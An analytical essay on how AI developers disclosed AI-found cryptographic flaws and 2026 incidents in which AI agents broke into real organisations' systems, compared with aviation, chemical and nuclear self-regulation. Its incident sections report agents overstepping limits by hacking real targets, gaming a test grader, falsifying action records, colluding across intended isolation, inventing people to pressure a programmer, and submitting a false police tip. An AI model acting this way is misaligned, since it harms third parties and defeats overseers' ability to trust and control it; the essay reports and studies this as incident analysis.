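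In June 2025, OpenAI published a policy for disclosing flaws that its models find in other people's software, and deliberately set no fixed timeline. Anthropic kept a default deadline of 90 days. OpenAI's approach is easier on overworked volunteers, but it gives up the deadline that pressured large companies to hurry.

### HAWK, and a question without an answer

On 28 July 2026, Anthropic reported a serious weakness in HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that the American standards agency NIST was considering as a future standard. The weakness was in HAWK's mathematics, not its code, and two years of expert review had missed it. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found it in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000.

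Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, giving them between four and eight weeks' notice. That is less than 90 days, but nobody was using HAWK yet, so there were no customers to protect. On the day of publication, Anthropic also posted to NIST's public mailing list and released a full paper with working code. According to the specialist site PostQuantum.com, the designers withdrew HAWK the next day.

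All of this follows the software custom closely. HAWK had designers who could act on the report, and anyone could check the claim. Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, points out that an attack like this is easy to check because other people can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic added a step by giving advance copies to the US government and industry partners, whereas a software researcher would normally tell only the maker, or CERT if the maker did not answer.

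The company also asked what researchers should do if a model found weaknesses with immediate real-world effects. It thought universities, governments and industry would have to work out the answer together, which they had about four months to do.

### Three disclosures in five months

On 16 November Anthropic sent several academic cryptographers its results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The results became public two weeks later, along with CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The assessment was reassuring about the short term because the new method needs vastly more computation than older methods that are already far from feasible. CIRG still expected people to improve the new method.

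The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) was only days old at the time. Its 21 members advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. Otto (2026) noted in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website did not explain how it chooses cases or whether it has any formal authority. Steve Weis, who announced the group, works at Anthropic but insisted that it was independent of the company. The government paid for CERT after the worm, but cryptographers appear to have set up CIRG on their own initiative, while rumours of a much larger discovery were spreading online.

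On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, confirmed part of the rumour when it announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. Sabin (2026) reported in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* that the agency named neither the companies nor the algorithms. Three days later Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said that the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

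| | HAWK | Lattice results | Cryptography now in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who heard early | The designers in June; the US government and industry also got advance copies | Several academic cryptographers, on 16 November | The US government, some time before December |
| When the public heard | 28 July | 30 November | 2 December from the NSA, 5 December from the companies |
| What the public got | A paper and working code | The mathematical results and an outside assessment | An announcement that weaknesses exist |
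| Who could check it | Anyone able to run the code | Specialists | Only people with access to the secret findings |

The companies sensibly became more secretive as the possible damage grew, but they also changed whom they told first, from the designers to other cryptographers and then to a government. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government and the laboratories held private talks in the summer, so officials may have known for months. He writes that one of the officials' fears was that China might steal the work.

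A software maker has little use for a flaw in its program except to repair it, but a code-breaking agency could use a flaw in an algorithm against other countries for as long as they trust that algorithm. The NSA had previously exploited a flaw in Windows for years. It told Microsoft only after somebody had stolen its hacking tool, which criminals then used in the WannaCry attack of May 2017. In December 2026 the agency urged people to replace the weak cryptography. There is no public evidence that it delayed the warning for its own use, and VandeHei reports that it went public sooner than the companies expected. However, outsiders have no way of knowing how it weighed exploiting the flaw against warning the public.

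### A flaw that nobody owns

Telling the government first was partly necessary because the algorithms had no single maker to notify. Thousands of companies build the same algorithms into browsers, bank systems, phones and factory equipment. Even when NIST replaces a standard, it cannot update all those products itself.

Software researchers have faced smaller versions of this problem. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The flaw affected many companies' products, so he secretly brought the main companies together, and they released their fixes on the same day in July. Kaminsky asked other experts not to speculate publicly about the details for another month, but someone guessed correctly, and the details were public in 13 days.

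A deadline is much less effective when many companies share a flaw. If 20 companies must all repair it and each has an independent 90% chance of finishing on time, there is about an 88% chance that at least one will miss the deadline. A finder who publishes on day 90 would then expose that company's customers, even if the company could not have moved faster. When the flaw is in an algorithm used worldwide, a threat to publish puts hardly any pressure on a particular company, since none of them is to blame for the mathematics.

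The repair also takes years. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that federal agencies have until 2030 to adopt post-quantum cryptography and that Google aims for 2029. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. If the two companies wait to publish until everyone has finished, they will keep the details secret for more than three years.

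There is a good argument for the companies' silence about the flaw, since they could announce the remedy without revealing it. A programmer can't repair a bug without knowing where it is, but a bank can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones. Naming the algorithm would show mathematicians where to look, whereas naming a product, as Project Zero now does within a week, reveals little about where the bug is in a program with millions of lines of code.

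But the remedy works less well if the weak scheme isn't named. An organisation that can't replace everything at once doesn't know what to replace first. CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics so that the system stays secure if one fails, but designers who don't know which older schemes are weak can't be sure of including a sound one. Delay also hurts people whose encrypted data has already been collected. The NSA warned that adversaries are storing such data now to read later, and no upgrade will protect those copies.

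Keeping a flaw secret helps only until somebody else finds it. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research institute RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders rediscover just under 6% of a stock of secret software flaws in a year. Two companies found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other. They have not said whether they found the same weaknesses, but if they did, a third laboratory may soon find them too. The announcement may also have encouraged others to search, as Ding's model of safety warnings would predict.

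### Taking it on trust

Even a published result can be hard to check. Anthropic's July publication included a second finding, about a weakened version of a common cipher, that could not be tested simply by running it. The model took a week to find the method, and two researchers then spent nearly a month making sure it was right.

In December, outsiders had nothing to examine, so the best evidence for the claim came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which had learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as confirming that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse referred questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, to the NSA. His confirmation is useful, but the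 centre is a close partner of the NSA, the agency whose judgement people would most like to check.

People guessed because they had no details. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (2026) describes fears that attackers would soon be able to break into banks and large parts of the internet. The joint statement was partly meant to calm these fears. Some of the confusion arose because the harmless lattice results came out the same week.

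The companies could have made their claim easier to check without revealing any method. They could have published a digital fingerprint of a sealed document, which would later prove what they knew and when, as the Paris physicists' sealed envelope did after 1939. They could also let a few independent cryptographers read the findings in confidence and publish a verdict. Kaminsky did roughly this in 2008, when experts who had accused him of exaggerating heard the details in private and vouched for him. CIRG has members with the right expertise, but secrecy would put them in much the same position as METR, because they could state their conclusions but not show most of the evidence.

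CIRG asked the laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. At present, a company's silence about an algorithm could mean that its models tried to break it and failed, that they succeeded, or that nobody asked them to try. Buyers in Dye's model of disclosure face the same uncertainty when a firm is silent, because it may or may not have tested its product. A list of failed attacks would help the public choose which algorithms to move to, but attackers could also use it to see which ones to leave alone and perhaps, from what it omits, which ones to study.

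Coordinated disclosure of software flaws asks finders to wait before they publish, but not to stop looking. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration went further and asked the laboratories to pause AI research into cryptography. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, cites Reuters as confirming that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all did so. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the NSA disputes such accounts. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI had argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had warned that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making similar discoveries. A pause is also harder to verify than a 90-day deadline, because a laboratory cannot see whether its rivals have stopped using their models to break codes.

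## Disclosing incidents: the AI agent break-ins of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged that their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken into other companies' systems. Most of the break-ins happened during tests of hacking skill, which developers commonly run with some of a model's safeguards switched off. A developer that discloses such a break-in can expect bad publicity, angry victims and possibly a lawsuit, whereas people who report a flaw in someone else's software usually get credit for it.

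### From July to October

The model-sharing site Hugging Face discovered an attack in July and shut the intruders out on the 13th. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*, the company disclosed the AI-powered breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

OpenAI's initial disclosure was short. On 28 July it added that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, while OpenAI's update consisted of seven bullet points. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from security researchers and executives to say more.

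In response to OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic checked its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began on 23 July, searched 141,006 test runs, and by the next day had found three cases in which Claude had entered a real organisation's systems. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July and published on 30 July. The two organisations it reached straight away had not noticed the break-ins.

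Meanwhile, on 28 July, security staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw unusual data leaving a hacking test. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of this test with several models. In ten of them, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several people and used them to press a programmer to accept harmful code, but the programmer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert and published its account on 4 August. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and admitted it had been too slow to reconsider this as models improved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed on 23 October, alongside an independent report.

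Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins during tests. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express covered Google's in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

On 9 September Anthropic took back part of what it had written in July about its three cases. It had described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because it had told Claude that there was no internet access when a mistake had left a connection open. It had also been somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped after recognising that its target was real. Researchers had since replayed the incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 behaved much the same when they made it clearer that the target was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The newest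 model kept attacking in most replays, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic now blamed recklessness and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. It also reported a fourth break-in, from January, which it had missed in its hurried July search. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, which record its models' actions and reasoning, and found no other case as serious.

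A company that publishes within a week will sometimes get the explanation wrong. Anyone who read only the July post would have judged Claude too favorably. Prompt disclosure is therefore much more useful when the company also publishes its corrections.

A month later, on 9 October, Anthropic reported milder misconduct in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes Claude submitting forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. On 18 July, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form for tips, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" (quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026).

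The site's spam filter or staff marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. Anthropic named none of the organisations involved, partly at their request. The Philadelphia police identified themselves in a statement that described Anthropic's report as still to come, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

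| Incident | When it happened | When someone found it | Who made it public | Who investigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI accepted responsibility on 21 July | Both companies, the security firm CrowdStrike, METR and Redwood Research |
| Claude enters three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July | Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular; METR engaged later |
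| Agents target real people in a British test | 25–28 July | 28 July | AISI, 4 August | AISI and Anthropic; AISI also planned a METR review |
| Claude breaks into further systems | January | August | Anthropic, 9 September | Anthropic; METR engaged |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | Philadelphia police and Anthropic, 9 October | Anthropic |

Companies and testers published within days or weeks of learning about an incident, but incidents took much longer to discover. The January break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and the false tip for about two. In the recorded cases, poor monitoring delayed disclosure more than reluctance did. But the table includes only incidents that somebody revealed, so it would omit any break-in that a developer found and concealed.

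### Why they came forward

OpenAI had good reason to fear exposure, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was reconstructing it. If Hugging Face had traced the agents to OpenAI before OpenAI came forward, OpenAI would have looked far worse. Fear of exposure explains Anthropic's disclosures less well. Its victims had noticed nothing, some of the break-ins were months old, and a police department is unlikely to investigate spam. But Anthropic could not be sure the break-ins would stay secret. Staff at Irregular knew about the July cases, and Anthropic found the January case while collecting transcripts for METR.

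Legal duty is the weakest explanation for why companies disclosed the incidents publicly. California did not require a report on the Hugging Face break-in, and European rules required companies to inform officials, not the public.

The first disclosure put pressure on other developers. Anthropic began its search two days after OpenAI's announcement and says it did so in response. The announcement may have shown Anthropic that such a thing could happen, or Anthropic may have expected customers and journalists to ask whether Claude had done the same. In Dye's model of disclosure, silence does a firm little harm while buyers think it may have nothing to report. After 21 July, a developer that had never looked could still truthfully say it knew of no break-ins, but people had more reason to ask why it hadn't looked. Anthropic added to the pressure by urging other laboratories to carry out similar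 reviews. Meta's and Google's confirmations fit this explanation, although their timing alone can't prove it.

Developers also benefited from a reputation for candour. In July, Anthropic commended OpenAI for publishing, then listed how its own cases differed: Anthropic had found them itself, its models had not broken out of a sealed environment, and its newest model had stopped. A cynic could read that comparison as advertising. The September report is harder to explain as advertising, because it gave up most of the flattering comparison.

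By autumn both companies were making disclosure routine. On 16 September OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, along with reports of six cases, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Anthropic promised a regular process with clear criteria for what it would report and when. The October report covered conduct that had done little harm and that almost nobody had noticed, so it looks more like the result of a policy than of fear of being caught.

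The sequence therefore best supports the explanation that the first disclosure put pressure on others to disclose. Fear of exposure seems to have prompted OpenAI's announcement, and reputation seems to have mattered more later. Without OpenAI's post, Anthropic would probably not have searched in July and would have had nothing to disclose. OpenAI might have said much less if its agents had attacked a company with weaker security.

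It is too early to call disclosure an established norm. Anthropic told other developers what it expected of them, and several disclosed incidents, so both beliefs in Bicchieri's definition have begun to form. But no developer has yet faced visible consequences for keeping quiet, while those that disclosed have. In October the White House described Claude's conduct as "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", and in November California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack.

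### Six days at OpenAI

On 21 July OpenAI said its models had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, concluded instead that the agents had broken in mainly to find out how the test's automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. The test's creators estimated that this was true of 30–40% of its targets.

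Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigated with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. Cotra later held up the report, which was partly her own work, as a good example. The investigators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, including which models took part, how the agents reasoned and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded similar conduct during training since May and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, which continued after 13 July. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal inquiry or its plans to prevent a repeat.

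OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which its staff had picked by searching for signs of the attack. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much broader set, about 1,300 transcripts in all. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another. To check what was missing, they randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

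It took the investigators three visits to learn that "PHASEONE", a term that kept appearing in the messages, was a name, usually of an agent that had been handing out work to hundreds of others. Until then, they had assumed it was a stage in the agents' plans.

About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but wanted to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. Every example METR found was a small trial, and wherever agents gave a reason, they meant to deceive the grader, not people.

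Nobody could read that many transcripts in six days, since a single one often ran to millions of words or word fragments. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, using about $400,000 of free access from OpenAI. About one in twenty of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. In its reading, the model made mistakes, tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and once failed to say clearly that an agent's conduct was plainly malicious, and METR could not rule out that it had lied.

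The main model in the attack was an internal prototype. OpenAI had since cut off access to it, even for its own researchers, so the investigators could not run it. According to The Decoder, METR had said that a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, full transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar behaviour. METR got most of the transcripts and spoke to nine researchers. It could describe in detail what the agents had done, but not how training had led them to do it or whether they would do something worse.

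OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR could state whether the cuts mattered. It wrote that, apart from the cuts marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

METR also acknowledged worrying that its report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators after an accident. This worry influenced some of its choices in drafting, editing and negotiating the cuts, but METR stood by its findings.

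OpenAI had shown that a developer could let outsiders investigate after an accident, and its closest rival, Anthropic, soon offered them better terms. In September Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate its four break-ins, with the option of more time. METR could see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees could share confidential information with it.

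### Below the threshold

California and the European Union already had reporting duties in July 2026. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold. The state's law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, and defines it as one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
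- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law reserves this term for dangers on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

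Except in cases of deception, the law requires a report only after somebody has been hurt or something very costly has happened. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so only the rule about deception could plausibly have applied. It arguably did, because the agents falsified records during a test of hacking, not one designed to provoke deceit. But the target of the deception was an automatic grader, and officials would also have had to conclude that the episode showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

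The EU's AI Act also defines serious incidents mainly by their harm, such as death, serious damage to health or property, or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An accompanying code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and asks for a first report within five days. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But as GovAI points out, the European rules don't require an outside investigation or routine sharing of lessons with the rest of the industry. OpenAI's public announcement prompted Anthropic to search its transcripts, which a report to officials in Brussels would not have done by itself.

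Neither law could make a company report an incident it hadn't noticed. Both also place their duties on developers, but in the British case a government tester was running the models.

GovAI's brief, published on 18 September, recommends that lawmakers:

1. include near misses, events that could have done serious harm but didn't;
2. cover models during training, testing and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
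4. make it easier to tell whose agent did something;
5. specify which records developers must keep;
6. try out "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and frankly;
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and see that others learn the lessons.

The summer's events show why most of these would help. Every break-in in the table happened during testing. Hugging Face announced the attack five days before OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility, and a smaller victim might never have learned whose agents had attacked it. METR's transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' working environments reset themselves.

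Near misses need a careful definition, however. If every attempt by an agent to get round a restriction counts, a developer could send officials thousands of reports a week, and the few that matter would be hard to find. The first automatic scan in Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, and the company ended up with the same four break-ins. A workable rule might require a prompt report when an agent acts without permission on a system outside the test, and a periodic count of milder cases.

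### Why pilots report their mistakes

At a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting AI incidents. He compared it to aviation, where people study near misses as well as crashes. AsiaOne reports that participating countries would first agree on common categories of incident and on what information to share, and then find a secure way to exchange it. Wong noted that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from the companies that make them, but that users of AI also come across serious failures.

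The airline industry learned the value of sharing reports of near misses from a disaster. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

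The American aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting programme in 1975. Pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over receiving the reports in 1976. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, put the reports in a public database and send out warnings about urgent hazards. The regulator agrees not to use the reports to punish people, and it normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections do not cover crimes or accidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others have filed more than two million reports.

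Some of the conditions that made this work in aviation also exist in AI. Airlines fly the same aircraft into the same airports, so crews can learn from one another's mistakes. AI developers share hazards too. One firm built the tests in all four of Anthropic's break-ins, and METR notes that agents from more than one company have set up improvised message boards. Like airlines, AI developers also have a common interest in preventing a disaster that would turn the public against all of them.

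Anonymity would be much harder to provide. NASA can describe a near miss without revealing which of thousands of crews was involved, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. A report that 1,200 agents had organised themselves on a hidden message board would probably identify the company to anyone in the field. If the report left out enough detail to protect the company, other developers might learn too little from it to fix their own systems.

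Immunity works in aviation because pilots fear the regulator that offers it. An AI company has more to fear from lawsuits, lost customers and politicians than from a regulator. A regulator can promise not to fine the company, but only legislators could stop a plaintiff from using the company's report in court, and nobody can stop customers from leaving. Broad immunity could also protect a reckless developer, so a safe harbour for AI would need to exclude deliberate violations and accidents that hurt people, as aviation's does.

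AI also lacks an equivalent of NASA, which had technical skill, no power to punish pilots and no stake in the airlines. METR comes closest, but companies decide what it may see. AISI has the skill and isn't a regulator, and it gained some credibility by reporting its own failure in August. But an American company might hesitate to confide in a foreign government.

Aviation handles crashes separately. When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates whether or not the airline agrees, and it can demand records and testimony. It can publish a harsh report without risking its access to the next wreck. A similar body for AI could have chosen its own dates in July and also examined the attack on OpenAI's systems.

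For smaller incidents, employees may be a better counterpart to pilots than companies are. A pilot usually knows when she has nearly hit something, and an engineer who reads a troubling transcript may likewise recognize a problem before managers have decided how to classify it. A neutral body could collect these reports from several companies and publish the common hazards after a delay, making it harder to trace a report to one employer. But the engineer would be handing over trade secrets, so she would need legal protection against her employer as well as the state.

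## Chemicals and nuclear power: self-policing after a disaster

The nuclear and chemical industries each began policing themselves after an accident at one company turned the public against the whole industry. In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and American nuclear operators responded by setting up a body of inspectors. In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical manufacturers responded by adopting a code of conduct. The inspectors had much more power over the companies than the code did.

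### Responsible Care

Canadian chemical companies launched the code, called Responsible Care, in 1985, and the main American trade association had adopted it by 1989. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), describe polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% in the 1980s. Only people who lived near a plant distinguished between chemical companies, so a careful company could do little for its own reputation. Jennifer Nash, who compared such codes across industries, found that trade associations impose them only where the public already thinks the industry is unsafe or can't be trusted.

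Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. The code on pollution required companies to keep reducing waste but did not specify by how much, and a company could have met it by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that ignored the code, but it had never done so.

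King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using the emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of the most dangerous substances counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the mildest. They then predicted each plant's emissions from its size and the type of chemicals it made, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

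Firms that polluted more than others in their part of the industry were more likely to be members. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. After 1990 non-members sped up, while members kept to about their old pace. When King and Lenox looked only at firms that joined or left after 1990, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though there were few such firms. They were therefore fairly confident that the programme had not helped, and less sure that it had done harm.

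Membership may have protected dirty firms from scrutiny, because a label that every member carries makes a dirty firm look like a clean one, which is the opposite of unraveling. Investors seem to have valued the label. According to the Tuck School of Business's *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, King also found that an accident at one chemical company did much less damage to the share prices of others after Responsible Care began.

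### Fewer accidents, more pollution

Later studies reached conflicting results, partly because they measured different things. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from the effect of existing differences between firms that join and firms that don't. They predicted membership from factors that should not affect a given plant's pollution, such as the characteristics of the firm's other plants. On average, members' plants released 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution between 1988 and 2001 than comparable plants owned by non-members. Pollution was falling by about 4% a year across the sample, so the gap was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

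The same two economists found that membership reduced accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates a reduction of about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69%, using one method. Another method, which matches members' plants with similar plants of non-members, gives a reduction of only 0.66 per 100, so the true size of the effect is uncertain.

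A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, whereas slightly higher routine emissions cost the company very little. King and Lenox point out that the chemical companies had joined forces to protect their reputation rather than the air or the rivers; a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what people think.

When the press reported these criticisms, the industry answered that it had replaced the old codes with a new management system (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, members also had to hire outside auditors. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compares 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010 and finds that the audits had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Preliminary results in *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution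 Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) show that members' emissions fell relative to those of other plants after the audits began, but they were still higher, and the rate of decline had not changed.

Accidents are rare, so researchers could easily miss a modest improvement. The audits also checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing goals, not how much it polluted. By then, the law required much of what the programme did. Vidovic and colleagues cite an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of Responsible Care's original activities in 1988 and 75% in 2002. Non-members therefore had to do most of the same things, which left less difference between them and members.

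### Inspectors from other plants

The presidential commission on Three Mile Island urged nuclear operators to set and police their own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) draws on well over a hundred interviews to explain how INPO changed the industry. The title refers to the operators' discovery that an accident at any plant could ruin them all.

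After the 2010 oil spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. At that time 26 companies operated 104 American reactors at 66 sites. Every two years an INPO team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each site, watching how staff ran the plant and handled emergencies on a simulator. About a third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other operators for that one visit. People who run similar reactors know where staff are tempted to take shortcuts. They have not grown used to the shortcuts at the plant they are visiting, which gives some protection against the normalization of deviance.

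INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site got a 4 has to explain why on the spot. A 5 leads to a shutdown, but INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. At the dinner with other guests, INPO names only the sites that earned a 1.

The grades also affect what operators pay for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers, covers damage to the plants. It charges well-rated plants less, and its staff may read the grades at INPO's office but don't get copies. An operator that left INPO, which none had ever done, would have to show NEIL that it had arranged equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover.

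The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government agency that can close a plant, backs INPO. In December 1984 INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where some employees slept on the job. INPO made more inspections and wrote letters to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, but wasn't satisfied with the response. Prompted by INPO's concerns, the NRC ordered the plant to shut in March 1987. When the company submitted a restart plan, a panel convened by INPO criticised it severely, and several top executives lost their jobs.

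According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* (2010), INPO also persuaded some companies in its first 15 years to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed safety problems. Idle reactors earn nothing, so these companies gave up revenue to meet INPO's standards. Nobody has recorded anything comparable for Responsible Care.

### Better plants and secret grades

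INPO's president told the oil spill commission that a typical American reactor had produced about 63% of its maximum possible power in the 1980s and now produced about 91%. The average reactor had gone from about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year to none, and workers' exposure to radiation had fallen by a factor of six.

It is hard to know how much of this INPO achieved. Every operator belonged to it, so economists can't compare members with non-members as they did for chemicals. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and from the late 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. The figures also describe routine operation, and a plant can run smoothly for years while a serious fault develops. By 2002 INPO had been inspecting American plants for about two decades. That year, workers at the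 Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten away part of the reactor's steel lid, leaving a layer about a quarter of an inch thick. David Lochbaum (2017), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, writes that a breach could have caused an accident worse than Three Mile Island. Managers had repeatedly obstructed cleaning and inspection to save money and restart the reactor sooner.

People who live near a plant don't learn its grade. INPO removes the plant's name from useful lessons and shares them on a private website. It also tells the NRC about serious problems, but the public sees neither the lessons nor these warnings. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could withhold the safety reports that INPO gave it voluntarily. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has complained that some inspections were not rigorous enough and that INPO depends on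 industry money.

Secrecy probably makes staff franker with inspectors, as confidentiality does for pilots who report mistakes. But it also stops outsiders from checking whether INPO grades too generously, and companies with a shared reputation have a reason to hide faults as well as to fix them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging evidence about both companies began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. METR's position at Anthropic is almost the opposite of INPO's, since METR can publish its conclusions but can't penalise the company.

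### What gave INPO its power

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Members | At most 160 of about 1,500 firms | All nuclear operators, 26 in 2010 |
| Who assessed them | Each company assessed itself | INPO's staff and people from other operators |
| What they assessed | Whether the company had adopted the practices | How well people ran the plant |
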